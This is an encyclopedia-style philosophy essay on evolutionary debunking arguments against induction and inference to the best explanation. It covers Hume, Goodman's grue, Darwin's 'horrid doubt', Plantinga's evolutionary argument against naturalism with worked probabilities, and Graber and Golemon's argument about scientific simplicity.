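# Evolutionary debunking arguments against induction and inference to the best explanation

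## Induction, abduction and what it means to debunk a method

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the biological history of the human mind as a reason for people to trust some of their beliefs, or some of their ways of forming beliefs, less than they do. The best-known ones concern morality. If natural selection gave human beings their moral feelings because those feelings helped small groups to cooperate, it is hard to see why they should also be a guide to moral facts that hold independently of anyone's mind. A smaller literature applies the same reasoning to the methods of science and common sense, particularly induction and inference to the best explanation. People generalise from experience and choose between explanations with brains that evolved under selection for leaving descendants. Philosophers disagree about whether this history is a reason to doubt the methods, and the dispute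 is awkward because biologists used those methods to work out the history.

### Two ways of going beyond the evidence

*Induction* is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the everyday example of inferring that the next piece of bread will be nourishing because bread of the same appearance always has been so far. Physicists do the same when they infer from tested pieces of copper the law that all copper conducts electricity.

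*Abduction*, also called inference to the best explanation, is accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton in the kitchen one morning, and concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have staged the scene, but these explanations are contrived. The discovery of Neptune involved the same kind of reasoning. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted on the assumption that there were only seven planets. One possible explanation was that the theory was wrong. But it had been so successful that John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each thought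 an undiscovered eighth planet was a better explanation, and other astronomers found the planet not much later.

Neither induction nor abduction guarantees its conclusion. In induction, the reasoner appeals only to observed frequencies, while in abduction she appeals to explanatory merit, perhaps along with frequencies. The distinction is less sharp than it seems. A person who has seen many grey elephants and no others may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what she has seen, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman counted induction as a special type of abduction. If he was right, an argument that discredits all abduction also discredits induction.

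Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on abduction, divided it into two stages, generating candidate explanations and selecting among them. In the second stage, scientists use *theoretical virtues*, features such as simplicity, unity and coherence, to rank explanations that fit the data equally well. For instance, Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether make the same predictions, and most arguments for preferring Einstein's are based on its not needing an aether. If nobody thinks of the true explanation, even careful selection will yield only what Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of abduction, called "the best of a bad lot". If somebody does think of it, ranking by theoretical virtues will favour it only if those virtues are related to truth. Our evolved minds affect both stages, because they influence which explanations we think of and which of those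 seem simple to us.

*Scientific realism*, the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true of a world independent of our minds, relies heavily on abduction. When J. J. Thomson concluded from the behaviour of cathode rays in electric and magnetic fields that they consist of negatively charged particles, he had no sample of observed electrons to generalise from. He accepted the particles because he could see no other plausible explanation of his results. Van Fraassen denies that we are ever warranted in choosing between theories that agree about everything observable, and realists usually reply that explanatory merit can justify the choice. An argument that undermines abduction is therefore a bigger problem for realists than for people who never believed in the unobservable parts of physics.

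### Hume's problem and Goodman's

David Hume set out the classic problem of induction in 1739, and again more briefly in 1748. Anyone who expects the next piece of bread to be nourishing because past bread was assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume considered two kinds of argument for this principle. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, can establish only what nobody can conceive to be false, but anyone can conceive of nature changing so that tomorrow's bread is poison. An argument from experience would have to infer that the principle will hold in future because it has held so far, which already assumes the principle. So there is no non-circular argument for it. Commentators still dispute whether Hume concluded that induction is unjustified, or only that reasoning is not what leads people to it. He thought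 people go on making such inferences because of custom, which he classed among the "natural instincts".

Nelson Goodman, in the twentieth century, showed that an instinct to expect more of the same would not be enough, because too many things count as "the same". His invented word "grue" makes the point. Let *t* be 1 January 2030. Then:

*An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.*

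Suppose that a gemmologist has examined a hundred emeralds by the end of 2029 and found them all green. Each is also grue, since it is green and she examined it before *t*. The hundred emeralds are therefore instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". On 2 January 2030 she picks up an emerald that nobody has examined before. It will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, because "grue" means blue for a stone first examined after *t*. (No emerald has to change colour for this to happen. Those that nobody examined before *t* would have been blue all along.) Examining more emeralds in 2029 would not have helped her, because each additional green one would also have fitted both hypotheses. It is also easy to define any number of other words like "grue" that lead to further incompatible predictions.

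An obvious objection is that "grue", unlike "green", has a date in its definition. Goodman replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, by introducing "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* and blue, or not so examined and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so we can't choose between them by the form of their definitions.

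This example defeats what Thorn and Schurz (2024) describe as a rudimentary principle of induction, that we should expect any generalisation that holds in the observed sample to hold outside it as well. Applied to the gemmologist's notebook, the principle recommends both predictions. Swoyer (2003) finds the same problem in every sort of inductive inference, not just those involving trick words, from a child's learning a first language to chains of inference in archaeology, and concludes that learners need some way to restrict the hypotheses they consider, that is, a preference that the data do not supply.

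Goodman thought that people prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. That seems right as a description of what people do, but it doesn't explain why they favoured "green" in those earlier predictions. Infants generalise before they have any words, so something earlier than language must already guide them, and our evolutionary history is an obvious place to look for it.

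### How a belief loses its support

Debunkers rely on the idea of an *undercutting defeater*, which is information that removes a belief's support without being evidence that the belief is false. Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, give the example of Nysha, who comes to believe that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because she read it in a book. She then finds out that the author made things up to get a book published, and had never visited Namibia, read about it or spoken with anyone who had been there. Nysha should give up her belief, even though she has learned nothing that counts against there being monarchs in Namibia. A survey of the country's butterflies that found no monarchs, by contrast, would be evidence that her belief is false.

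Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces debunking to two premises. In the causal premise the debunker names the process that explains why someone holds a belief. In the epistemic premise she claims that this process is "off track", by which Kahane means that it does not track the truth, as when a person settles a question by flipping a coin. It follows that the belief is unjustified. Kahane writes about beliefs, mostly ethical ones. The arguments that matter for induction and abduction have a method as their target, and for a method M the schema becomes:

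1. People rely on M because of a certain process of origin.
2. That process did not depend on M's being reliable, that is, on its tendency to yield true or accurate beliefs in the conditions where people use it.
3. Anyone who learns this loses her support for relying on M.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies the debunker's last step. One proposal is the Lucky Accident principle, on which relying on a method is unjustified if you believe that its reliability does not help explain why you rely on it.

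To fit the schema, an off-track process must explain a belief so completely that it leaves no role for anything that tracks the truth. Finding some cause unrelated to truth is not enough, because every belief has one. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this does not undermine relativity. It is also a mistake to require that the fact believed help explain the belief. Tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why anyone expects it today, and Korman and Locke use this point to reject the principle that a belief is defeated whenever we are not entitled to think that the fact itself explains it. That principle would defeat all predictions, even without evolutionary premises. A debunker of induction therefore does better to ask whether the *method's* general reliability helps explain why people use it, since its past successes could in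 principle have contributed to its use.

Even a successful debunking argument leaves open whether the beliefs are true. Korman (2019) notes in *Debunking arguments* that the debunked beliefs might all be accurate by chance. Someone with independent grounds for a belief can also fall back on those. This is why, on Kahane's account, the origins of beliefs matter most where people have no further reasons to give and can only appeal to how things strike them, which is already the case with induction if Hume was right.

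### What the debunker adds to Hume

Hume's problem arises because induction has no independent justification, so it would arise even for a creature with no evolutionary history. Many philosophers reply that no basic source of belief, including the senses, can be justified independently, and that it is therefore a mistake to demand this of induction. The debunker can accept that reply. She allows people to start out trusting their methods, then argues that accepted science gives them reason to doubt one of them.

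Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, expresses the difference as two principles. Under the stronger principle, a belief loses its justification if we lack independent evidence that the mechanism behind it is reliable. Koon rejects this principle because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check the five senses as a group without using them. Under the weaker principle, which he accepts, a belief loses its justification if the balance of independent evidence suggests that the mechanism is unreliable. His target is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of our minds, but he states the principle for belief-forming mechanisms in general.

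Koon thinks that facts about origin alone can be evidence of unreliability. In his example, a physicist hands Pete a clicking black box and assures him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns from the manufacturer that the box was designed as a metronome and thrown out because it couldn't keep time. He should now stop trusting it as a detector, though he still knows nothing about the fields, or even whether they exist. Koon's explanation is that things made or selected for one job are nearly always useless at any other job picked at random. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. This is a statistical rule, and more specific knowledge can override it. How far it bears on induction depends on whether working out what will happen next is a different job from the one that selection favoured, which Pete's case doesn't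 settle.

The debunker therefore has an empirical burden that Hume never had, because she has to explain how we came to have the method. A trait spreads by *selection* when having it causes its bearers to leave more offspring. Koon points out that every selected trait was selected "for survival", so an informative explanation has to identify which of the trait's effects made the difference. Vision was selected because it gave accurate information about the surroundings. In another of his invented cases, a child's conviction that monsters roam the house at night was selected because it kept children in bed, out of reach of leopards, which it did whether or not it was true. A trait can also become common through *drift*, when its bearers happen to leave more offspring for reasons unconnected with it. Or it can be a *by-product*, which persists because it comes along with something that selection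 did favour, as the sound of the heartbeat comes with the pumping of blood. Drift would suit the debunker best, because the method's reliability would then play no part in explaining why it spread. By-products are harder to assess, because a habit of inference might be a side effect of a mechanism that selection kept for its accuracy about something else, and some of that accuracy might carry over.

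### The theory under its own suspicion

Koon holds that when evidence casts doubt on a method, one has to set aside the method's own results in deciding how to respond. In one example, a researcher tells her colleague Alex that she has spiked his coffee with a drug that gave half the subjects in its clinical trials vivid hallucinations of geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He cannot cite the geese as proof that he isn't hallucinating, but he can still use everything else he knows, including what she told him about the trials.

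The example no longer works if induction takes the place of Alex's eyesight, because the warning itself rests on an induction from the subjects of the trials to Alex. If he has to set induction aside, he loses the warning as well as his belief about the geese, and then he has no reason to set anything aside.

An evolutionary argument against induction or abduction faces a similar difficulty, because the case for evolution uses both methods. Biologists reason from the fossils and genomes they have examined to those that nobody has, and they accept common descent and natural selection because these explain the evidence far better than any rival does. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) answers a milder version of this objection in ethics, that moral debunkers rely on principles about justification which are as open to debunking as moral beliefs are. A moral debunker can still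 keep her biology even if those principles are debunked, whereas someone who debunks induction puts the biology at risk too. The wholesale version of the worry, often called Darwin's doubt, extends to every method.

An argument is *self-defeating* when accepting its conclusion removes the grounds for one of its own premises or steps. An evolutionary argument against all induction, or against all abduction, seems plainly self-defeating. A debunker could try to avoid this by choosing a narrower target, such as the preference for simple theories or the use of abduction about things no one can observe, but she would then have to explain how biologists could have arrived at the theory of evolution without relying on the method she rejects.

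## The argument that evolution undermines all our thinking

In July 1881, Charles Darwin wrote to the philosopher William Graham about Graham's book *The Creed of Science*. Darwin shared Graham's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance, but he did not think he could rely on it. He wrote that a "horrid doubt" always arose in him about whether the convictions of the human mind, which had developed from the minds of lower animals, were "at all trustworthy" (*To William Graham 3 July 1881*, in Epsilon, an online archive of letters). He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

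The worry that evolution undermines all our thinking is called Darwin's doubt after this letter, but Darwin himself seems to have meant something narrower. In *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, Wollen (2021) traces the doubt through his letters and autobiography and finds it only where he discusses God and other abstruse questions that people answer by intuition. In 1860, Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the subject was too profound for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. Eight weeks after his letter to Graham, he told another correspondent that he had little faith in the intuitions of a mind that had developed from one like an animal's. He added that he could not doubt this development, but he would have had to doubt it if he distrusted all human thinking.

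In Graham's reply, *From William Graham [before 5 August 1881]*, he objected that surely nobody thinks evolution throws suspicion on our powers of reasoning, which developed in the same way as intuition and which other animals share. He asked why intuition, the faculty that gives reasoning its data, should be treated differently. Graham thought this comparison removed the doubt about intuition, but a sceptic can instead use it to extend the doubt to reasoning.

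### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, gives the general doubt its best-known form. He uses three letters. N is *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. E is the claim that our cognitive faculties arose in the way that current evolutionary theory describes. R is the claim that those faculties are reliable, meaning roughly that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. The argument then runs:

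1. P(R | N&E), the probability of R given both N and E, is either low or inscrutable, which means that we cannot tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N&E and sees this has an undercutting defeater for R.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for every belief her faculties produce, and those are all the beliefs she has.
4. N&E is one of them, so she cannot rationally accept it.

Plantinga's case for the first step starts from the fact that natural selection acts on what animals do. A hominid who runs away from tigers will tend to leave more descendants than one who doesn't, whatever either of them believes. Selection can therefore favour true beliefs only if they have some connection with useful behaviour. So that we don't flatter ourselves, Plantinga asks us to think about an imaginary population of thinking creatures on another planet, and he lists four ways in which their beliefs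 might relate to their behaviour:

- Beliefs do not cause behaviour at all. Philosophers call this *epiphenomenalism*.
- Beliefs cause behaviour, but not because of their content, that is, what they are beliefs about. For a materialist, a belief is a structure of neurons. It affects the muscles through its connections and firing rates, and it would apparently have the same effects if it meant something else.
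- The content of beliefs affects behaviour, but for the worse, so that the creatures would be fitter without beliefs.
- The content of beliefs affects behaviour, and the behaviour is adaptive. Common sense takes this view of human beings.

If content has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot favour true content over false. Plantinga thinks that even if content does affect behaviour, as common sense holds, selection favours true beliefs less than one would expect, because an action results from a belief together with a desire. He imagines a prehistoric hominid called Paul who runs from a tiger. Paul might run because he wants to live and believes that tigers are dangerous, or because he wants to pet the tiger and believes that running away is the best way to do it. One lucky mistake would not make Paul's beliefs mostly false, so Plantinga adds a systematic one. If Paul thinks that every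 plant and animal is a witch, his belief "that witch is good to eat" is always false, but he still eats the right things. Evan Fales, among others, replies that false premises cannot guide action reliably.

To combine these possibilities, Plantinga ignores the harmful case as very unlikely and writes C for the claim that content affects behaviour. The probability of R is then a weighted average:

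P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C) × P(C | N&E) + P(R | N&E&not-C) × P(not-C | N&E)

Plantinga suggests that the probability of R is 0.9 if content affects behaviour and 0.2 if it doesn't. He puts the probability of C at 0.3, because he finds it hard to see how a materialist could give content any causal role. The overall probability of R is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation here laughable, and thinks rough estimates are enough.

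The estimate depends more on the probability of C than he allows. He notes that if C and not-C were equally probable, the answer would be about 0.55, and he treats this as no significant change, although his standard for "low" was less than a half. A naturalist who thinks it obvious that beliefs guide action because of what they are about might give C a probability of 0.9, which would raise the estimate to 0.83. The low estimate therefore depends mostly on a disputed claim in the philosophy of mind, that materialists probably cannot avoid the conclusion that the content of beliefs has no causal effect.

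Even that claim might not be enough. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, argues that a belief's content is conceptually linked to the behaviour it leads to, so selection would favour true belief even if content itself caused nothing. Suppose a certain neural structure makes a thirsty animal walk south. It would be odd to interpret this structure as the belief that the only water is to the north. If its tendency to send thirsty animals south is part of what makes it a belief that there is water to the south, then animals with this structure will find water when the belief is true and go thirsty when it is false. Plantinga's estimate of 0.2 assumes that no such link exists.

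### A thousand independent beliefs

Plantinga considers a related objection from reductive materialists, who hold that having a certain content just is having certain neural properties, so that content does cause behaviour. He replies that the truth of the content still makes no difference, because the neural properties would cause adaptive behaviour whether the content they constitute was true or false. He concludes that we should put the probability that any given belief is true at about one half. He then asks how likely a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs would be to have at least three quarters of them true, which he takes to be the minimum for reliability.

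This is the same as the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. One adds up the number of ways to get 750 heads, 751 heads and so on up to 1,000, and divides by 2 to the power of 1,000:

P(at least 750 true) = [C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] / 2^1000 ≈ 7 × 10^−59

Here C(1000, 750) is the number of ways to choose 750 beliefs out of 1,000. The result agrees with Plantinga's figure of less than 10^−58. It is so small because the average number of true beliefs would be 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, which puts 750 nearly 16 standard deviations above the average.

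But the calculation is correct only if the beliefs are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't change the probability that the others are true. Beliefs that come from the same eyes or the same memory are not independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 beliefs come from ten faculties, a hundred from each, and that each faculty has an even chance of getting everything right or everything wrong. Any single belief still has a probability of one half of being true. For at least 750 beliefs to be true, at least eight of the ten faculties must be right, and the chance of that is (45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or about 5.5 per cent. If the 1,000 beliefs are either all true or all false, the chance is 50 per cent.

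The same assumption about single beliefs is compatible with a probability for R anywhere from 10^−58 to one half, depending on how the beliefs are related. Plantinga's example of Paul involves strong dependence, since Paul's beliefs about plants and animals are all false for the same reason. Giving up independence does not justify confidence in R, because a probability of one half is too low for that. But the argument then depends on the one half, not on the tiny probability that seems to follow from it.

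The figure of one half needs more support than Plantinga gives it. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) discuss an earlier statement of his argument, but one of their points applies here. Suppose that once we know a set of beliefs produces adaptive behaviour, its truth makes no further difference to whether it will evolve. True beliefs could still be more likely to evolve than false ones, because they may produce adaptive behaviour more often. Similarly, they argue, a low barometer reading is good evidence that it will rain tomorrow, unless we already know that a storm is coming, in which case the reading adds nothing.

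### From a probability to a defeater

Fitelson and Sober also think that Plantinga chooses from the wrong set of possibilities. Zebras could not have evolved machine guns to use against lions, even if guns would have been more useful than running away, because no ancestral zebra had one for selection to favour. Similarly, we can imagine a Paul who believes in witch-trees and behaves as well as his neighbours, but Plantinga's argument requires that such systems of belief were among the variants that actually existed. Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that anyone could show this. Their objection removes the main reason for calling P(R | N&E) low in the case where beliefs guide action, though it doesn't establish that the probability is high.

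Their other objections would apply even if the probability were low. Someone who draws the seven of diamonds, and has independent evidence that the deck was standard and the draw was random, should accept that an event with a probability of 1 in 52 happened. An evolutionary naturalist might likewise have grounds for R that don't come from N&E, or might treat R as a basic belief that needs no theoretical support. R is also a simplification, because people are reliable about some subjects and not about others. A more accurate statement would be a long conjunction with one clause for each subject. Even a very good theory can give such a conjunction a low probability. If the theory gave each of 500 independent clauses a probability of 0.99, the whole conjunction would have a probability of less than 0.01.

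Fitelson and Sober think inscrutable probabilities are an even weaker basis for doubt. Many people who understand special relativity have no idea how probable it is given that birds fly, and this is no reason for them to stop believing it. Doubt about R, the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, also doesn't automatically extend to everything else we believe. A person could give up the claim that at least 90 per cent of her beliefs are true and keep the claim that at least half are, so Plantinga would also have to defeat the more modest claims.

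Plantinga relies on analogies to bridge the gap. In one, you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of his instruments unreliable. You cannot say how likely yours is to work, but you would not believe its reading if you had no other information about the temperature. This is a good case for the inscrutable option, and clearly a better comparison than birds and relativity, because an instrument's origin bears on whether it works. Plantinga adds that a naturalist cannot get independent information about her faculties, because if she went to a laboratory at MIT to have them tested, she would need them to find the laboratory and read the results.

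The disagreement therefore comes down to whether people need a prior reason to trust their own faculties, as the owner of a thermometer needs some reason to trust it. If they don't, being unable to work out P(R | N&E) does not undermine their trust. Plantinga answers that someone who learned that a demon might have created her to be deceived, and who could not estimate the chance of this, would lose even a basic trust in her faculties. This answer comes close to demanding independent evidence of reliability, which Koon rejected as a demand that leads to general scepticism. Claiming instead that P(R | N&E) is low avoids this difficulty, but it depends on the disputed estimates.

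Plantinga once offered a second, "preliminary" argument that N&E is probably false because R is true. Fitelson and Sober showed that the probabilities it used were inconsistent. Plantinga took R to be nearly certain, but improbable given N&E, and gave naturalism and theism comparable starting probabilities with no other serious candidates. If each starts at about a half, and R is improbable on one of them, R cannot be nearly certain overall. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admits an error in the argument, which he describes as confusing the probability of R by itself with its probability given our background knowledge. He maintains that the main argument is unaffected, and it does not use those probabilities.

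### Nagel's version

Thomas Nagel makes a version of the argument in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) without using Paul's strange beliefs or any numbers. He argues that even if a way of forming beliefs helped our ancestors survive, that does not entitle us to trust it when we construct theories of the world as a whole. Evolutionary naturalism is such a theory, so its supporters undermine their confidence in the abilities they used to reach it. Nagel also thinks that nobody can restore this confidence by pointing out that selection might well have given us the capacity to recognise logical truths, because anyone who reasons this way is already relying on logic. Plantinga turns to God, whereas Nagel looks for principles in nature itself that would make the appearance of minds capable of understanding it less of an accident.

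Nagel's version is harder to answer than Plantinga's because Nagel can concede that our ancestors needed true beliefs about tigers and water. But his argument still depends on a gap between everyday thinking and theory. Fitelson and Sober agree that a device can be reliable in the environment where it evolved and fail in a new one, but they add that some procedures may work equally well in both. *Modus ponens*, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", may be useful for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. They recommend that evolutionists admit they are fallible, as scientists generally do. Narrower debunking arguments, which target simplicity and inference to the best explanation, start from the separate question of whether induction and abduction carry over to new environments as well as modus ponens does.

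### The charge of self-defeat

A sceptic might use the same materials to attack R itself. Machuca, in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, sets out her argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped our belief-forming processes.
2. Selection favours only survival and reproduction.
3. False beliefs can be as advantageous for survival and reproduction as true ones.
4. Therefore, the belief that our belief-forming processes are reliable is unjustified.

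The usual objection is that this argument is self-defeating. Anyone who makes it has used her own belief-forming processes to learn about evolution and to see that the conclusion follows. If she has no justification for thinking those processes reliable, she has no compelling reason to accept the premises or the inference. The conclusion removes her grounds for the premises but doesn't contradict them, since natural selection may have shaped us even if nobody is justified in believing it did.

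One reply is that the sceptic need not believe the premises. She borrows them from an opponent who does, and draws out their consequences. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which one assumes a claim to show that it leads to an unacceptable result. Machuca quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought the sceptic was "quite within his rights in assuming science in order to refute science". Let J be the claim that the opponent is justified in accepting all three premises. If the sceptic's reasoning is good, J implies that the opponent is not justified in trusting his faculties, and therefore not justified in accepting the premises. J then implies its own falsehood, so J is false.

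This reply works, but it shows only that the sceptic's opponent cannot justifiably hold the three premises together, which is less than she wanted. It does not show that his faculties are unreliable, or even that he should doubt them, because his reason for doubting them was the set of premises he has now lost. He can give up one premise and keep the rest of his beliefs, and most naturalists would give up the third. Machuca would object that any evidence that true beliefs were more useful to our ancestors must come from the faculties under suspicion, and he thinks this circularity may be as bad as self-defeat. He suggests, without asserting it, that reason may have no way out of the problem, and he suspends judgement about whether our faculties are reliable.

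The sceptic can also reply that she did believe the premises at first, and gave them up once they had led her to her conclusion. Plantinga discusses a similar reply from the naturalist, who hopes that his defeater will defeat itself and leave him where he began. Plantinga argues that this puts the naturalist in a loop, because when he loses the defeater he goes back to trusting his faculties and believing N&E, which gives him the defeater again. After a few rounds, Plantinga says, the naturalist might as well set the problem aside, as Hume did when he played backgammon.

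A sceptic who gives up her premises hopes to end the loop trusting nothing. Suppose an office worker reads a notice saying that someone has replaced many of the office's notices with fakes. If she realises that this notice might also be fake, she cannot rely on it, but she is unlikely to go back to trusting all the others. Andrew Moon, as Machuca reports, holds that a global debunking argument can be self-defeating and still defeat the beliefs it targets.

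The comparison with the office is not quite fair, because the reader still knows that people sometimes play tricks with notices. A sceptic who has given up all her premises has no such knowledge. She has only the possibility that our faculties mislead us, which Descartes could raise with his demon, without any biology. She may still be right to suspend judgement, but she can no longer give evolutionary theory as her reason.

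### Keeping evolution and giving up naturalism

Unlike the sceptic, Plantinga believes R, and he says that he has no quarrel with the theory of evolution or with human descent from apes. He thinks N&E defeats itself, so he proposes to drop N. Since he does not accept N, he never acquires the defeater that he thinks naturalists have, and the charge of self-defeat doesn't apply to him. He argues that when biologists call mutations random, they mean that mutations don't arise from the organism's design plan, which is compatible with God's having arranged them to produce creatures capable of knowledge. The sceptic's conclusion would rule out induction and abduction for everyone, but if Plantinga is right, a theist can keep using them and can accept the theory of evolution that biologists reached by using them.

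Plantinga therefore has to show that theists are better placed to trust their faculties. Fitelson and Sober point out that a God who set evolution going and left it alone would make reliable faculties no more probable than evolution alone does, so Plantinga needs a God who influenced the outcome. It is also unclear whether such a God would give people minds that make systematic errors in reasoning, as many cognitive scientists think ours do. An evolutionist, by contrast, would not be surprised if people were good at practical matters and less gifted at philosophy and theology. And if someone challenges all the rules of inference at once, the theist can't answer without begging the question either, because he needs some of those rules to argue that a God who does not deceive designed his mind.

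## Arguments aimed at simplicity and at inference to the best explanation

Fales's objection to Plantinga, that false premises cannot guide action reliably, does not rule out a narrower argument. Even if natural selection made people reliable about tigers and water, they might have acquired a habit of reasoning that works in everyday life but fails in physics. Graber and Golemon (2019), in *Plantinga Redux*, suggest that the preference for simple theories is such a habit. They call their argument exploratory, and neither takes a final view on whether it is sound.

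They begin with an example from the philosopher David Enoch. Josh has many beliefs about a distant village in Nepal, and a very high proportion of them are true. He insists that he is only following hunches. We would probably not believe him, because such a close match between his beliefs and the facts must have some explanation. If we became convinced that it had none, we would start to doubt that his beliefs were true. According to Graber and Golemon, realists about science are committed to a similar match, between the theories that scientists prefer for their simplicity and the theories that are true. Their argument runs:

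1. If a wholly naturalistic account of human origins is correct, nothing explains why our preference for simplicity should lead us to true theories.
2. If nothing explains this, it would be a miracle if it happened, so simplicity is probably not a guide to truth.
3. If simplicity is probably not a guide to truth, scientific realism is false.
4. Therefore, if a wholly naturalistic account of human origins is correct, scientific realism is false.

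Graber and Golemon define realism as the view that we are *justified* in believing our best theories to be approximately true, so to refute it they only have to undermine that justification. They say little to defend the second step, leaving it to the general literature on debunking.

### Why a realist needs simplicity

To show that realism depends on simplicity, Graber and Golemon imagine a society whose science is like ours, except that its scientists choose between rival theories with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. With two rivals, they would choose the right one half the time, and less often with more. It would be a miracle if most of that society's accepted theories were true.

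Scientists seem to use simplicity to choose between theories. Copernicus and his follower Rheticus thought it important that their system was simpler and more unified than Ptolemy's, which Graber and Golemon say made the same predictions. Physicists postulated one unseen particle, the neutrino, to account for the energy and spin missing in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity. As the philosopher Daniel Nolan points out, two or three unseen particles would have accounted for them too, but physicists would have dismissed such a theory as needlessly extravagant. Hauke Riesch interviewed working scientists and found that only a few rejected Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler theories, although many regarded it as a convenience rather than a guide to truth. This doesn't help realists, because they believe theories that scientists may have chosen for convenience.

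Graber and Golemon admit that a lot depends on how often simplicity decides between theories. Suppose that experiments settle nine choices out of ten and pick the right theory 95 per cent of the time, while simplicity settles the tenth and does no better than chance. Scientists would still choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905). But this calculation is probably too favourable to the realist, because it counts only the choices scientists notice making. Nobody ran an experiment to decide between one neutrino and two in the original cases of beta decay, because nobody took the second theory seriously. If scientists exclude most possible rivals in this way before they test anything, simplicity affects nearly every choice.

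### Where the preference came from

Graber and Golemon then look for an origin that would explain why a preference for simplicity leads to truth. They consider a purely cultural origin, though they doubt it because the preference seems to appear in traditional Chinese and African thought as well as in Europe. In one invented history, an untalented Greek artist who could produce only plain work persuaded his customers that plainness was the height of beauty, and scientists eventually inherited the taste. If the preference had arisen this way, it would be very surprising for it to lead to true theories.

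A more promising suggestion is that scientists who preferred simple theories had more success than their colleagues and taught their students to share the preference. Graber and Golemon object that the preference is older than the first approximately true scientific theory, so it cannot have come from the success of such theories. Aristotle, Aquinas and Ockham all relied on simplicity, yet Aristotelian physics, which is not even approximately true, dominated until at least the fifteenth century. The objection is even stronger against the idea that true scientific theories helped our prehistoric ancestors survive, because those ancestors had no such theories.

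Scientists might have borrowed their preference for simplicity from mathematicians. But a method works in a field because of something about that field. Microscopes are useful for studying cells because cells are small and microscopes magnify, but nobody would expect a microscope to help with studying subatomic particles. If simplicity leads to truth in mathematics because of what mathematical objects are like, we have no reason to expect it to lead to truth about atoms.

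Graber and Golemon also discuss several biological origins:

- *Cognitive economy.* The brain accounts for about 20 per cent of the energy that the body uses at rest. Simple explanations probably take less processing, so selection may have favoured people who were content with them.
- *Health.* Symmetrical faces and bodies are a sign of good development, and symmetrical shapes have simpler equations than asymmetrical ones. A liking for simplicity may have come from a liking for healthy mates.
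- *Understanding other people.* If Sarah gets up to fetch food, she is probably hungry, and is unlikely to be carrying out some elaborate calculation. Simple explanations of behaviour tend to be true, and people who could predict their neighbours had an advantage.
- *Everyday physics.* People who made simple assumptions about how objects move may have predicted falling rocks better.

Graber and Golemon reject the first two because they make no mention of truth. That seems too quick for cognitive economy, because a shortcut that saved energy but regularly gave wrong answers about food or danger would have done more harm than good. At best, though, this connects simplicity with truth in everyday matters, and the suggestion about other people provides the same connection. Graber and Golemon accept that connection but deny that it extends to particle physics.

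Graber and Golemon object to everyday physics on the different ground that our untutored ideas about motion are false, although they predict well in ordinary conditions. Following Fales, they argue that rules which get true predictions out of a false theory must be special to that theory, and so could not work in science generally. But Fales was writing about how creatures use their beliefs to reach conclusions, whereas a preference for simplicity is a way of choosing what to believe. That preference might still have favoured the more accurate of several false theories of motion, and it might work elsewhere. To show that it doesn't, Graber and Golemon would need a reason that doesn't depend on everyday physics being false.

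The objection about dates also has a gap, since it addresses where the preference came from but not why scientists have kept it. Graber and Golemon's own history includes Einstein, who thought much less of simplicity as a guide early in his career. He came to trust it after struggling for three years with his theory of gravitation, which he was able to finish by letting simple mathematical conditions determine his equations. Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, quotes the November 1915 paper in which Einstein reported that the theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 45 seconds of arc per century, without any special hypothesis. Einstein therefore relied on simplicity partly because it had worked for him. However, inferring from this success that simplicity leads to truth requires assuming that a theory which predicts so well is probably true, and Einstein's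 case gives no independent support for that assumption.

### From people to particles

Graber and Golemon need to limit their scepticism to science. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that scientific methods are continuous with everyday ones, so doubts about science spread to everything. Graber and Golemon reply that they accept simplicity in everyday reasoning and question only its use in a new field. They therefore avoid a conclusion so broad that evolutionary theory would count against it.

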